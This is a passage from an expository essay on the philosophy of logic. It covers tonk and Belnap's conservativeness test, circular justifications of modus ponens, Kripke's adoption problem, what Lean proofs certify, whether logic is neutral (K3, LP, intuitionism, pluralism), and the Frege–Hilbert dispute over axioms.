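The first rule is like inferring "A or B" from A, and the second is like inferring B from "A and B". Together they let you infer any sentence from any other. From "2 and 2 are 4", you can infer "2 and 2 are 4 tonk 2 and 2 are 5", and then "2 and 2 are 5". If Maria is on the train, the axiom "not H" is true, and the same steps lead from it to "not H tonk O" and then to O. A system with these rules can therefore derive every falsehood in its language, even if all its axioms are true.

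Prior was attacking the idea that the rules for a logical word are enough to give it a meaning. Suppose A is true and B is false. The first rule preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, and the second only if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the only two ways to satisfy both rules are to make every sentence true or to make every sentence false.

In 1962 Nuel Belnap replied that people may define a connective by its rules, but only against the background of what they can already derive. The new rules should not allow any new derivations among sentences that don't contain the new word. Logicians call an addition that meets this condition a conservative extension. "And" meets it, because you can infer "A and B" only if you have both A and B, and all you can infer from it is A and B. Tonk fails because its rules let you derive O from "not H", and neither sentence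 contains "tonk".

Belnap also noted that tonk's rules could be harmless with a different consequence relation, as Romero Rodríguez explains. The collapse depends on transitivity, the principle that if one statement entails a second and the second entails a third, then the first entails the third. Without it, one could accept both of tonk's steps but not the step from A to B. But giving up transitivity means losing the usual way of building long proofs from short steps.

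The result of Belnap's test depends on which rules the system already has. Adding tonk to a system that can already derive every sentence is a conservative extension, since there is nothing new to derive. The test can also reject good rules. The earlier system with two forms of axiom and modus ponens cannot prove ((H → O) → H) → H, although this is true in all four models. Adding the classical rules for "not" makes it provable, so "not" fails the test there even though its rules preserve truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* also reports problems for the proposal. Belnap's test can stop a new connective from damaging a good system, but it cannot show that the system was good to begin with.

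### Defending a rule by using it

Philosophers have long asked how anyone could justify induction, the practice of inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. Saying that induction has usually worked so far, and so will usually work, is itself an induction. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction has the same problem. Suppose we defend modus ponens like this:

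1. Suppose "A" and "A → B" are true.
2. If "A" and "A → B" are true, so is "B", according to the truth table for "→".
3. So "B" is true.

The last step uses modus ponens. For Haack, the real trouble is that a bad rule has an equally good defence of this kind. She gave the name "modus morons" to the rule for inferring A from B and A → B. For example, "if Maria is in the office, she is not at home" and "Maria is not at home" would lead to "Maria is in the office", even if she is on a train. Varzi, in a review of Haack's *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, sets out the defence:

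1. Suppose "B" and "A → B" are true.
2. Then if "B" is true, "A → B" is true.
3. If "A" is true, then line 2 holds, according to the truth table for "→".
4. So "A" is true.

Line 2 is the "then" part of line 3, so line 4 follows by modus morons. We can't object that this step is invalid, because the two arguments were supposed to settle whether such steps are valid.

The two rules still work very differently in practice. We can see this by replacing modus ponens with modus morons in the system that proved H → H in five lines, while keeping all its axioms.

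1. O → (H → O) (form 1)
2. (H → O) → (O → (H → O)) (form 1)
3. H → O (modus morons, lines 1 and 2)
4. O (modus morons, lines 3 and 1)

Any sentence can take the place of O here. With the same axioms, all of them logical truths, one rule yields only logical truths, while modus morons yields every sentence. So someone who wants to believe some sentences and not others has a reason to drop modus morons. This does not fully answer Haack, because seeing that the system is useless takes some reasoning, and a bad rule need not derive everything. The rule for inferring "O" from "not H", for example, merely gives the wrong answer when Maria is on a train.

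Michael Dummett defended the circular argument for modus ponens by distinguishing two purposes an argument can have. An argument meant to persuade someone must not assume what that person doubts. But an argument can also explain why something we already accept is true, and Dummett thought deduction needs only an explanation. According to Varzi, Haack answered that already being convinced doesn't make us justified, and that modus morons could have an explanation of the same kind. According to *Knowledge of Validity*, philosophers who accept circular arguments for rules have a more modest aim. They don't expect to persuade a sceptic who refuses to reason by modus ponens, but they think people who do reason this way can become justified in believing the rule is valid.

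Boghossian (2001) points out in *Knowledge of Logic* that if an argument could never support a rule that it uses, nobody could have any justification for the most basic rules. Experience would not help, because comparing theories with observations also requires modus ponens. A sceptic would then have no right to use deduction either, even to argue for scepticism.

This is a good reason to reject the ban, but we still need a way to decide which circular arguments to trust. Saying that justification must end somewhere is not enough either, and Schechter and Enoch (2006) find that line of thought unsatisfactory in *Meaning and Justification*. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian suggests that basic deductive reasoning is "blind but blameless", and that the meanings of logical words help to explain why. On this view, being disposed to use modus ponens is part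 of understanding "if". Nobody needs modus morons to understand "if", so people who used it would not have this excuse. Williamson disagrees. He holds that someone can understand a logical word by ordinary standards and still reject any given rule for it.

Another reply starts from what people want a logic for. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) proposes an inductively strong argument for deduction relative to one aim, and a deductively valid argument for induction relative to another. Because the aims differ, neither justification is circular. However, the paper does not claim to justify the two together, and someone who doubts both at once would still have no form of inference to start from.

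In practice, we can check rules against cases. The table of models has a row in which modus morons leads from truths to a falsehood, but no such row for modus ponens. Reading the table requires some logic, so this would not satisfy a complete sceptic, but anyone who can read it can see the difference between the two rules. Whether a rule preserves truth also doesn't depend on whether anyone can justify it.

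### Learning a missing rule

In lectures in 1974, Kripke asked what it would take for a person to adopt a basic rule they lacked. He was responding to W. V. Quine, who wrote in 1951 that no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. Quine had earlier used a version of Carroll's regress against the idea that logic rests on conventions. The conventions would have to be general, so people would need logic to apply them to particular cases. Kripke thought the same objection applied to treating logical laws as hypotheses. His lecture appeared in print as *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024).

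Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote Kripke's example of a man who does not see that a universal statement implies its instances. He believes that all ravens are black, but he can't infer that a raven in a dark room is black. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes this too. But this is another universal statement, so to apply it to ravens he would have to make the kind of inference he can't make.

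Romina Padró named this the adoption problem and developed it in her 2015 doctoral dissertation. According to PhilPeople's summary of one of her later papers, a person adopts a rule by first accepting a logical principle and then, because of this, beginning to infer in accordance with it. For the most basic principles, the second step seems to require the ability it is supposed to create. Hlobil (2025) presents the alleged result as a dilemma in which adopting such a principle is either unnecessary or impossible.

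The problem covers fewer rules than it may seem to. Cohnitz and Nicolai imagine someone who can't infer "something is white" from "this paper is white". Suppose we tell this person that if a particular thing has a property, then something has it. They can apply this to the paper and its whiteness, then use modus ponens to get the conclusion. They need to be able to apply a general pattern to a case and to use modus ponens, but they don't need to have the new rule already. Someone with these two skills could also learn disjunctive syllogism from a sentence that states it.

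Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, question even the argument about the basic rules. The argument assumes that following a rule means inferring from the rule what to do. But if every inference required following a rule, and following a rule always required another inference, nobody could finish an inference. A tennis player who has decided to come to the net after first serves can do so without working out each time what the decision implies. The argument also assumes that a person must have the needed ability before hearing the rule, but hearing it might produce both the ability and its first use.

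Boghossian and Wright then give a different argument, using Padró's fictional character Harry. Harry can see that all the biscuits on a tray are chocolate fingers, but his understanding of "all" does not commit him to inferring anything about a particular biscuit. Any statement of the missing rule would use "all" or an equivalent, which Harry would interpret in his own limited sense, so he could not learn from the statement that he should do anything new. Hearing it might still cause him to start making the inference, but he would not be following the statement as he understood it.

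Williamson answers that people change how they reason in other ways. In one of his examples, a pupil doesn't find mathematical induction compelling. Mathematical induction proves something for all natural numbers by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The pupil accepts the method on the teacher's authority, practises it, and eventually uses it with confidence. Another example is a philosopher who comes to reject excluded middle and trains himself to stop relying on it. People can also imitate others, or their earlier selves, without deriving the new way of reasoning from a statement of it. Williamson calls the result "accepting" a logic, which he compares to accepting a scientific theory, and reserves "adopting" for whatever Kripke had shown to be impossible. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, also approach the question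 from Quine's side. Cohnitz and Nicolai credit them with replying similarly that knowing a principle is different from being able to reason by it, and that training can supply the ability.

Training seems to get around the adoption problem, but it works for bad rules as well as good ones. Williamson's pupil would give up mathematical induction if an eccentric new teacher said that recent work had discredited it. People can also replace good habits with bad ones while believing they are correcting themselves.

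### What a computer-checked proof certifies

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, separates axioms from rules. A small program, the kernel, applies the rules. In Lean, a proof of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Modus ponens applies such a function, and conditional proof constructs one. The proof of H → H is the function that returns its input.

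Ordinary mathematics in Lean also uses three standard axioms. Roughly stated, they are:

- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- If a relation connects two objects, then grouping objects by that relation puts them in the same group.
- If a collection is not empty, one can pick an object from it.

Excluded middle is not on the list, because Lean's library derives it from these axioms.

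Users can add their own axioms to Lean, even a false one such as "2 = 1". The kernel will accept it and apply the rules correctly, but since Lean can already prove that 2 is not 1, every sentence becomes provable. Lean can list all the axioms that a theorem depends on, so a reader can find the false one. The list also shows whether the user has left a placeholder where a proof should be.

A bug in the kernel is harder to notice. It could let through a step that does not follow, as a bad rule like modus morons would, while the list of axioms looked normal. Rocq, another proof checker, has had such bugs, and its developers keep a public list of the critical ones. As a precaution, programmers have written separate checkers for Lean proofs, and a faulty proof would have to get past each of them. Mistakes in the much larger programs that help people write proofs matter less, because the kernel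 checks the finished proof.

If the checkers accept a proof and work correctly, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms by Lean's rules. A reader who accepts those axioms and rules has every reason to accept the theorem.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean's mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by 0 gives 0 by convention. "1/0 = 0" is therefore a theorem about the library's division, but a reader thinking of ordinary division will take it for a mistake.

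## Whether there is a neutral logic that everyone can share

A computer-checked proof gives people a reason to believe its theorem only if they accept its rules. If there were rules that everyone could accept, people who disagreed about every axiom could still agree about what follows from what. On the umpire view, logic provides such rules because it has no content of its own to dispute.

### The umpire view and Williamson's attack on it

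In *The 'logic-as-umpire' view of logic*, Dutilh Novaes connects the view to Kant's question of what a mind must already have in order to represent any object at all. Kant thought the rules of logic were part of the answer. Christian Wolff, an earlier German philosopher, may have seen logic in much the same way. Dutilh Novaes thinks the umpire view makes good sense within Kant's philosophy, but has never found a convincing argument for it that non-Kantians could accept.

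In *Logic in the Wild*, the philosopher Patrick Girard (2024) offers a practical reason to treat logic as neutral ground, which is that people can discuss contentious matters more safely if they attend to how others reason instead of what they believe. His blog post *Finding Neutrality in Logic's Dialectical Enquiry* gives the example of a discussion about human origins. Excluding creationist arguments from the start would not be neutral, and neither would insisting on a divine explanation. People can use logic to check whether each position is coherent, but whether God exists is a question for other arguments.

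This is mainly neutrality about premises, which is easy to accept. But Girard points out that people also have to choose a standard of coherence. If they allow only valid proofs from agreed premises, a debate between a creationist and a biologist can hardly begin, since neither can prove their case. If they allow almost anything, both sides will seem coherent and the debate won't resolve anything.

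Williamson objects in his New York Times essay that people dispute the principles of logic just as they dispute those of any other science. Some philosophers reject excluded middle for borderline cases of rain, or for statements about the future. Others think that some contradictions are true. Some have used quantum mechanics to challenge the distributive law, which lets you pass from "X, and either Y or Z" to "either X and Y, or X and Z". They think "the particle is moving left, and it is either inside the region or outside it" can be true when "either the particle is moving left and inside the region, or it is moving left and outside it" is not.

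Williamson thinks classical logic survives all these challenges, but experts have made them seriously and argued about them rationally. If logic kept only its uncontroversial principles, he writes, "nothing would be left". In the Aeon essay that began with Maria, he adds that logicians have between them rejected every principle of standard logic in the past century. These logicians make sense, and arguing with them can be rewarding. This is hard to reconcile with Kant's claim that nobody could rationally debate the laws of logic.

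Williamson also denies that logic is uninformative. When Andrew Wiles and others proved Fermat's Last Theorem, they showed that the accepted axioms of mathematics imply it. "If the axioms are true, so is the theorem" is a truth of pure logic, yet mathematicians had tried to establish it for more than three centuries. A defender of the umpire view can fairly reply that an umpire can tell the players something they had missed about their own positions without joining either side.

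Disputes are a more serious problem, but they don't settle the matter either, because people might dispute a principle that really is neutral. It helps to look at what classical logic claims and how much its rivals have in common with it.

### Does logic claim that anything exists?

Classical logic can prove that Maria exists, without any axioms about her:

1. Everything is identical with itself. (logical truth)
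2. Maria is identical with Maria. (from line 1)
3. Something is identical with Maria. (from line 2)

The same three lines would prove that Pegasus, the winged horse of Greek myth, exists. Textbooks avoid this by allowing only names that stand for something. They also require every model to contain at least one object, so "something exists" is a logical truth even in a language without names.

Free logic, which logicians developed in the 1950s and 1960s, drops these assumptions. To infer "Maria is F" from "everything is F", or "something is F" from "Maria is F", you need the further premise that Maria exists. Some versions also allow a model with no objects, so "something exists" is no longer a logical truth in them.

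So logicians can remove the claim that something exists, though this makes logic somewhat less convenient. Williamson notes that people would still have to assume that most names refer, hesitating only over suspicious ones such as "Satan", or they could hardly apply a general statement to anything. Removing the claim also raises the question of whether "Pegasus is Pegasus" is true, and free logicians disagree about the answer.

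More sentences count as logical truths under the definition that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed in 1936 than under the one now in use. Tarski replaced the non-logical words of a sentence with variables, and counted the sentence as a logical truth if the result was true whatever the variables stood for. As Williamson explains in *Is Logic about Validity?*, "there are at least two things" can be expressed using only logical words, such as "some", "not" and "is identical with", so there is nothing to replace. Since there are at least two things, the sentence is a logical truth by Tarski's definition. The current definition excludes it because it is false in a model with a single object.

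Many philosophers see this as a reason to prefer the modern definition, since they think logical truths should not depend on how many things there are. Williamson questions the basis for this requirement. He regards logic as a search for the most general truths about the world, and reads excluded middle as a claim about every state of affairs, not about sentences. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better*, a 2025 talk on the logician Greg Restall's website, argues that this understanding of logic is idiosyncratic. According to the talk, it helps to explain some of Williamson's more surprising conclusions, such as that everything that exists exists necessarily, and a more orthodox understanding would undercut the arguments for them.

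### The continuum hypothesis inside logic

Two infinite collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. By this measure, there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no collection has a size in between.

The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute this hypothesis. As Nautilus explains in *How a Hypothesis Can Be Neither True Nor False*, Kurt Gödel found a model of the axioms without an in-between collection, and Paul Cohen later found a model with one. A neutral logic should presumably leave the question open too.

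Whether logic does so depends on what "all" and "some" can range over. In first-order logic they range over objects. In second-order logic they also range over collections of objects and over relations between objects. This makes it possible to talk about sizes in purely logical words, because two collections have the same size if there is some relation that pairs off their members. One can then define the size of the real numbers, and also the next size above that of the natural numbers. Here are two sentences built from these definitions:

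- Any collection that has either of these sizes has both.
- No collection has both of these sizes.

If the continuum hypothesis is true, the two sizes are the same, so the sentence "any collection that has either of these sizes has both" is true in every model. If the hypothesis is false, the sizes differ, and a large enough model contains a collection with one size but not the other. The sentence is therefore a logical truth of second-order logic exactly if the hypothesis is true. By similar reasoning, "no collection has both of these sizes" is a logical truth exactly if the hypothesis is false. (It is not simply the negation of the other sentence. In a small model no collection has either size, so both sentences are true.)

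One of these sentences is thus a logical truth, though the standard axioms don't determine which. In *Overgeneration in the Higher Infinite*, Florio and Incurvati set out two arguments that this conflicts with the neutrality of logic. The first is that if logic is neutral between opposing views, two mathematicians should be able to agree on which sentences are logical truths and still disagree about the continuum hypothesis, but here agreeing on the logical truths would settle their dispute. The second is that if logic adds no information, adding a logical truth to set theory should not settle a question that set theory left open.

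One reply is that second-order logic is not pure logic. Väänänen (2026), in *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*, argues that it is a fragment of set theory. It deals with collections of objects, while set theory also deals with collections of collections, and so on. Gödel pointed out in 1930 that no system of axioms and rules can yield all the logical truths of second-order logic, though first-order logic has such a system. Second-order logic has one too if we allow a wider class of models, named after the logician Leon Henkin, in which "every collection" may leave some collections out. With these models, neither of the two sentences about sizes is a logical truth. Väänänen describes how to get Henkin models from a model of set theory, so models like Gödel's and Cohen's provide a counterexample to each sentence.

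Whether second-order logic counts as pure logic depends on the test for what is logical, and the usual tests give conflicting results. Second-order logic passes the shuffling test, since shuffling objects doesn't change the size of any collection, but it fails if a logic must have a complete system of proof. Williamson would let the purpose of an inquiry decide which words to treat as logical. Someone studying the structure of time, for example, might treat "always" as a logical word. He says one could even treat "British" as a logical word, though nothing interesting would come of it. For someone who wants a neutral logic to settle disputes, completeness is a sensible requirement, because people can't consult rules that nobody could write down. That gives them a reason to stop at first-order logic.

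Florio and Incurvati want to keep second-order logic and suggest defining its models in terms of properties instead of sets. With this definition, standard set theory, even with second-order reasoning added, no longer proves that the sentence about sizes is a logical truth if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. A stronger, second-order version of set theory does prove this. But that theory already entails either the hypothesis or its negation, so they argue that people who accept the theory and agree about logic cannot legitimately disagree about the hypothesis.

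Georg Kreisel used a similar fact in 1967 to argue that second-order set theory settles the continuum hypothesis, since the hypothesis is either true in all of the theory's models or false in all of them. *Categorical large cardinals and the tension between categoricity and set-theoretic reflection* (2020) objects that this is less useful than it sounds, because without a complete proof system we can't work out which is the case. And someone who doubts that "every collection" has a definite meaning will have the same doubt about the collections used to describe the models.

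### Four logics compared

First-order logic avoids the trouble with the continuum hypothesis, but people still disagree about "not", "and" and "or". The table compares classical logic with three rivals. Intuitionistic logic comes from a philosophy of mathematics that identifies truth with proof. K3, or strong Kleene logic, is named after the logician Stephen Kleene and allows sentences that are neither true nor false. LP, the "logic of paradox", allows sentences that are both true and false. Its best-known advocate is the philosopher Graham Priest.

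| Principle | Classical | Intuitionistic | K3 | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded middle: "A or not A" | yes | no | no | yes |
| Double negation: from "not not A", infer "A" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Explosion: from "A and not A", infer anything | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Disjunctive syllogism: from "A or B" and "not A", infer "B" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "And" rules: from "A" and "B", infer "A and B", and the reverse | yes | yes | yes | yes |

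We can check the columns for K3 and LP by calculation. Both logics have three values, ordered false, middle and true, and the same rules for combining them. "Not" swaps true with false and leaves middle unchanged, "A and B" takes the lower value, and "A or B" takes the higher. The middle value means "neither true nor false" in K3 and "both true and false" in LP, so the two logics define validity differently. An argument is valid in K3 if its conclusion has the value true whenever all its premises do. In LP, where a sentence with the middle value is also true, an argument is valid if its conclusion never has the value false when all its premises are true or middle.

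Suppose Maria is standing in her doorway, and the sentence "Maria is at home" (H) has the middle value. Then "not H" and "H or not H" also have the middle value. In K3 a sentence with that value is not true, so excluded middle fails, while in LP it is both true and false, so excluded middle holds.

Suppose also that O, "Maria is in the office", is false. In LP, "H and not H" is true as well as false, but O is only false, so explosion fails. Disjunctive syllogism also fails, because its premises, "H or O" and "not H", both have the middle value while O is only false. In K3, neither argument has true premises here. The premises of disjunctive syllogism can be true in K3 only if H is false, and then O has to be true.

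Disjunctive syllogism was the only rule in Maria's original system, so someone who reasons by LP could not use that system to find her. When "if A then B" means "not A or B", modus ponens is disjunctive syllogism in another form, so LP lacks it too. Priest and others have added different conditionals to LP that obey modus ponens.

Of the principles in the table, only the "and" rules hold in all four logics. A few rules outside the table do too, such as inferring "A or B" from "A". But no sentence built from "not", "and" and "or" is a logical truth in all four, because K3 has no logical truths of this kind. In K3, if every simple sentence has the middle value, so does every sentence built from them, and none is true. So people who used only the shared rules could not prove anything without premises.

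Even the rules for "and" have had opponents. In 1948 Stanisław Jaśkowski, one of the inventors of natural deduction, proposed a logic for discussions between several people. One person may assert A and another B without anyone asserting "A and B", so his logic does not always let you infer "A and B" from A and B separately.

This makes the common ground look smaller than it is in practice. In LP you can still infer from "H or O" and "not H" that either Maria is in the office or she is both at home and not at home. Most people would dismiss the second possibility, and *Reflections on Williamson on Logic and Validity* (Priest 2024) explains how users of LP can do so too. When they reason about a subject they take to be free of contradictions, they add explosion as a rule that preserves truth for that subject, which gives them all the inferences of classical logic. They have to add a rule because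 "not both H and not H" is already a logical truth of LP, so adding it as an axiom would change nothing. Similarly, users of K3 or intuitionistic logic can add "A or not A" as a premise wherever they think it is safe.

The rules of all four logics are also meant never to lead from true premises to an untrue conclusion. The logics' advocates disagree about which rules achieve this because they disagree about truth itself. If some sentences are both true and false, disjunctive syllogism can lead from true premises to a conclusion that is only false, but if no sentences are both, LP rejects a good rule. Choosing truth-preserving rules therefore requires knowing something about what can be true, and logic can't be neutral about that.

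### A proof that intuitionists refuse

Intuitionistic logic began with the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that numbers and other mathematical objects are mental constructions. On this view, a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it. A proof of "A or B" must provide a proof of A or a proof of B, and a proof that some object has a property must provide an example of such an object.

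A short classical proof shows what this rules out. An irrational number, such as √2, is one that can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. The proof establishes that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. It starts by letting c be √2 to the power √2.

1. Either c is rational or c is irrational. (excluded middle)
2. If c is rational, it is an example, because √2 is irrational.
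3. If c is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The result is √2 to the power √2 × √2, which is √2 squared, or 2. So c to the power √2 is an example.
4. Either way, there is an example.

Intuitionists accept lines 2 and 3 but will not accept line 1 without a proof that c is rational or a proof that it is irrational. The argument gives two candidates but no way to tell which one works, so it does not provide an example.

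They still accept the conclusion, because it has another proof. The number log₂ 9, which is the power to which one must raise 2 to get 9, is irrational. If it were a fraction p/q, then 2^p would equal 9^q, but 2^p is even and 9^q is odd. And √2 to the power log₂ 9 is 3. Mathematicians have also known since the 1930s that c is irrational, so the example in line 3 is the one that works.

Nor can intuitionists say that excluded middle is false in a particular case. The following argument uses only steps that they accept:

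1. Suppose "not (A or not A)".
2. If A were true, "A or not A" would be true, which contradicts line 1. So "not A".
3. But then "A or not A" is true, which contradicts line 1 again.
4. So the supposition is wrong: "not not (A or not A)".

A classical logician would now remove the double negation and have excluded middle. Intuitionists stop at line 4. (K3 has double negation but blocks line 2, because in K3 a supposition that leads to a contradiction might be neither true nor false.)

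Still, the two sides do disagree. Williamson notes that in a language that can generalise over all propositions, intuitionists deny that every proposition is either true or not. A proof of this claim would give them a method for answering every yes-or-no question, and they think no such method exists. They deny the generalisation without offering a counterexample, since they could not consistently offer one.

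In 1933 Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a way to translate classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic. The translation replaces "A or B" with "not (not A and not B)", and "some number is F" with "not every number is not F". Every theorem of classical arithmetic becomes a theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic. Excluded middle, for example, becomes "not (not A and not not A)", which intuitionists accept. The translation leaves 0 = 1 unchanged, so if classical arithmetic could prove it, intuitionistic arithmetic could too. Intuitionists therefore can't reject classical arithmetic as inconsistent while trusting that their own is consistent.

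The translation gives both sides a long list of theorems they can accept, but they interpret those theorems differently. A classical mathematician takes "not every number is not F" to mean the same as "some number is F", while an intuitionist considers it weaker because it can be proved without finding such a number.

### Can everyone have their own logic?

In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that people may build whatever logic they like, as long as they state its rules clearly. He called this the principle of tolerance and wrote, "In logic, there are no morals." In his view, choosing a logic means choosing a language, and one language can be more useful than another but not more correct.

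Pearce (2023), in *Essays on the Foundations of Axiom and Logic Selection*, defends much of this position, although many philosophers think W. V. Quine refuted it. Pearce drops the principle of tolerance but agrees that validity depends on the language, since it is easy to construct a language in which disjunctive syllogism is invalid. Pearce also asks why logical facts should matter in practice. Even if the world had a perfectly classical structure, people might have good reasons to reason with vague words.

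Quine's early objection to conventions was his version of Carroll's regress. Another objection is that conventions fix only what a sentence means. Priest notes that "Melbourne is in the Southern Hemisphere" is true partly because of what its words mean and partly because of geography. He thinks the truth of excluded middle also depends on more than meaning. Aristotle, as Priest reads him, held that the future is open, so some statements about next year are not yet true or false. If excluded middle is true for the ordinary meanings of "or" and "not", Aristotle's view is wrong. But choosing a language in which excluded middle holds by stipulation would not show that his view is wrong.

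Quine later suggested that people who seem to reject a law of logic have changed the subject by giving "not" or "or" a new meaning. Williamson finds this implausible because intuitionists accuse classical mathematicians of making mistakes with the words both sides use, which they couldn't do if they were only giving those words new meanings. He also argues that meanings depend on a shared language, so two people can mean the same thing by "not" and reason with it differently.

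The peaceful solution also faces a technical obstacle. Suppose a single language has both a classical "not" and an intuitionistic "not", each with its usual rules for every sentence. If the intuitionistic negation of A is true, then assuming A lets us derive everything by explosion, including a contradiction with the classical "not". So the classical negation of A is true. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two negations are equivalent. The intuitionistic "not" then obeys the double negation rule that intuitionists reject. To share a language, one side would have to restrict its rules.

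In their book *Logical Pluralism* (2006), Jc Beall and Greg Restall locate the ambiguity in the word "valid" instead. They suggest that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, and that there are several good ways to understand "case". If cases are complete and consistent, the result is classical logic. If they are stages in the construction of mathematical knowledge, at which some questions are still undecided, the result is intuitionistic logic. If cases can be inconsistent, explosion fails. The proof about irrational powers is then valid in one sense and invalid in another, so both sides can be right about it.

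Logical pluralism works well for describing what different proofs achieve. An intuitionistic proof that something exists provides an example, while a classical one might not, and this is useful to know even for someone who accepts both. Pluralism helps less with deciding what to believe when a conclusion follows classically but not intuitionistically from premises we know. If the actual world is complete and consistent, the conclusion is true, and the lack of an intuitionistic proof gives us no reason to doubt it. If the world might be incomplete or inconsistent, we can't rely on the classical inference. So pluralists still need a view about whether the actual world is complete and consistent, which is the issue that divided the logicians.

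Girard has moved towards a more local kind of pluralism. In *Is There Such a Thing as Neutrality in Logic?*, he rejects a single universal logic and argues that people must negotiate neutrality in each inquiry. For example, mathematicians require consistency, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Neutrality vs Equality vs Equity* and related posts, he also accepts that logic is "not entirely neutral" because it rests on assumptions about truth. He worries that supposedly neutral standards can silence people who must give up more than others to take part.

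His book *A Logician's Code of Conduct*, published in July 2026, turns this into two principles. The University of Auckland's *Understanding each other across the divide* (2026) summarises them: people should be honest about the logical assumptions behind their claims, and should appeal only to standards negotiated for the inquiry. One of the book's main examples is the case of Peter Ellis, a New Zealand childcare worker convicted of sexual offences in 1993. Ellis died in 2019, before his final appeal. It went ahead partly because tikanga Māori, the customary law and practices of the Māori, recognises that a person's relationships and standing still matter after death. In 2022 the Supreme Court quashed his remaining convictions.

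The case shows that people who reason differently can cooperate, but it is weak evidence about rival logics. Common law and tikanga gave different weight to a dead man's interests, which is a disagreement about premises. The judges could take tikanga into account without giving up excluded middle or disjunctive syllogism. People can also negotiate a standard they all accept, but their agreement doesn't make it truth-preserving. If everyone at a meeting agreed to use modus morons, which infers A from B and "if A then B", they could still draw false conclusions from true premises.

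### Choosing a logic like a scientific theory

Williamson and Priest disagree about which logic is right, but they broadly agree about how to choose one. Both think logicians should compare logics the way scientists compare theories, by how well they fit the evidence, how simple they are, how much they explain and how few special exceptions they need. The evidence includes judgements about particular arguments, and some of it may turn out to be wrong, as in other sciences.

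Williamson thinks strength counts heavily in a logic's favor. A stronger logic answers more questions and draws more consequences from other theories. He argues that the general law of excluded middle is far more informative than its denial, just as Einstein's theory of special relativity is more informative than the statement that Einstein was wrong somewhere. Strength isn't enough on its own, because an inconsistent theory in classical logic entails every sentence and conflicts with all the evidence. But classical logic is both strong and simple, and mathematicians have relied on it with great success.

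Priest replies that a logic is not better just because it counts more arguments as valid, just as a theory of evolution would not be better just because it listed more species. Every logic determines whether a given argument is valid or invalid. Some of the extra arguments that classical logic counts as valid are also doubtful, such as the step from "not A" to "if A then B". If Maria is not at home, it seems odd to conclude that if she is at home, the Moon is made of cheese. On Priest's account, LP even has an advantage in scope, because it includes every classical model and adds models for inconsistent situations.

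Priest also disputes the historical record. Logicians formulated classical logic little more than a century ago, and by then mathematicians had been reasoning successfully for millennia. In the early calculus they used infinitely small quantities that behaved in contradictory ways. Later mathematicians rebuilt the calculus classically, but Priest thinks this shows only that classical logic is one way to formalise it.

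The success of mathematics supports classical logic as a working tool. It is weaker evidence against rival logics, since their defenders can recover classical reasoning in ordinary cases by adding assumptions. Williamson thinks these defenders make this sound too easy. When physicists apply a theorem, they replace its variables with words for physical things, and those words may be vague. A logician who rejects excluded middle for vague words can't assume that the theorem still holds for them, and has to show how much of applied mathematics remains valid.

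Comparing logics also requires logic, because one has to reason about a proposed logic to find out what follows from it. Kripke's adoption problem raises doubts about whether anyone could take up a basic rule by reasoning about it. Williamson observes that many advocates of three-valued logics rely on classical logic when they study their own systems. The calculation with K3 and LP above also relied on classical logic, by assuming that every sentence has exactly one of three values. Someone who rejects excluded middle because of vagueness should hesitate over that assumption, since if it can be vague whether a drizzle counts as rain, it can also be vague whether "it is raining" has the middle value. Some intuitionists are more consistent, since they study intuitionistic logic using only intuitionistic reasoning.

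This circularity doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Williamson points out that classical and intuitionistic logicians can each imitate the other's reasoning and see where it leads before they decide. The rivals also have no reason to disagree about much of what they need to compare. For example, anyone can check in finitely many steps whether a ten-line proof follows a given list of rules, so an intuitionist accepts that the answer is yes or no, and a user of LP has no reason to expect it to be both.

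## Why consistent axioms can be false, and why no list of axioms yields every truth

People who agree on a logic can use it to test axioms for consistency. Maria's axioms, "H or O" and "not H", pass the test, but "H or O" is false when she is on a train. Yet David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of his time, wrote to Gottlob Frege in December 1899 that axioms are true if they don't contradict one another.

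### Frege and Hilbert on what an axiom is

Hilbert had just published *Foundations of Geometry*, which contained new axioms for Euclid's geometry and proofs of their consistency. Frege saw no need for such proofs. He wrote to Hilbert that axioms are truths we know without proof, in geometry through spatial intuition, and that truths can't contradict one another. Hilbert answered that he had always said the reverse. If arbitrarily chosen axioms lead to no contradiction, he wrote, "then they are true and the things defined by the axioms exist".

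Frege and Hilbert meant different things by "axiom", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* explains. For Frege, an axiom was a thought, which is what a sentence expresses. Every thought has a definite subject, so an axiom about points was about points in space. For Hilbert, an axiom was a sentence in which words like "point" and "line" are placeholders. He told Frege that the "points" in his axioms could be love, law and a chimney-sweep, as long as the axioms held for them. Hilbert's axioms work rather like equations with unknowns, since they describe a pattern that many different things can fit.

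By "true", Hilbert may therefore have meant "true in some structure". *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (Dean 2020) supports this reading with an example from the same letter. Hilbert wrote that "Every equation has a root" is true as soon as one can add it to the other axioms of arithmetic without risking a contradiction. The statement is false of the real numbers, since no real number squared is −1, but true of the complex numbers. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order axioms is true in at least one structure, called a model. Maria's axioms, for example, are true in model 3, regardless of where she is.

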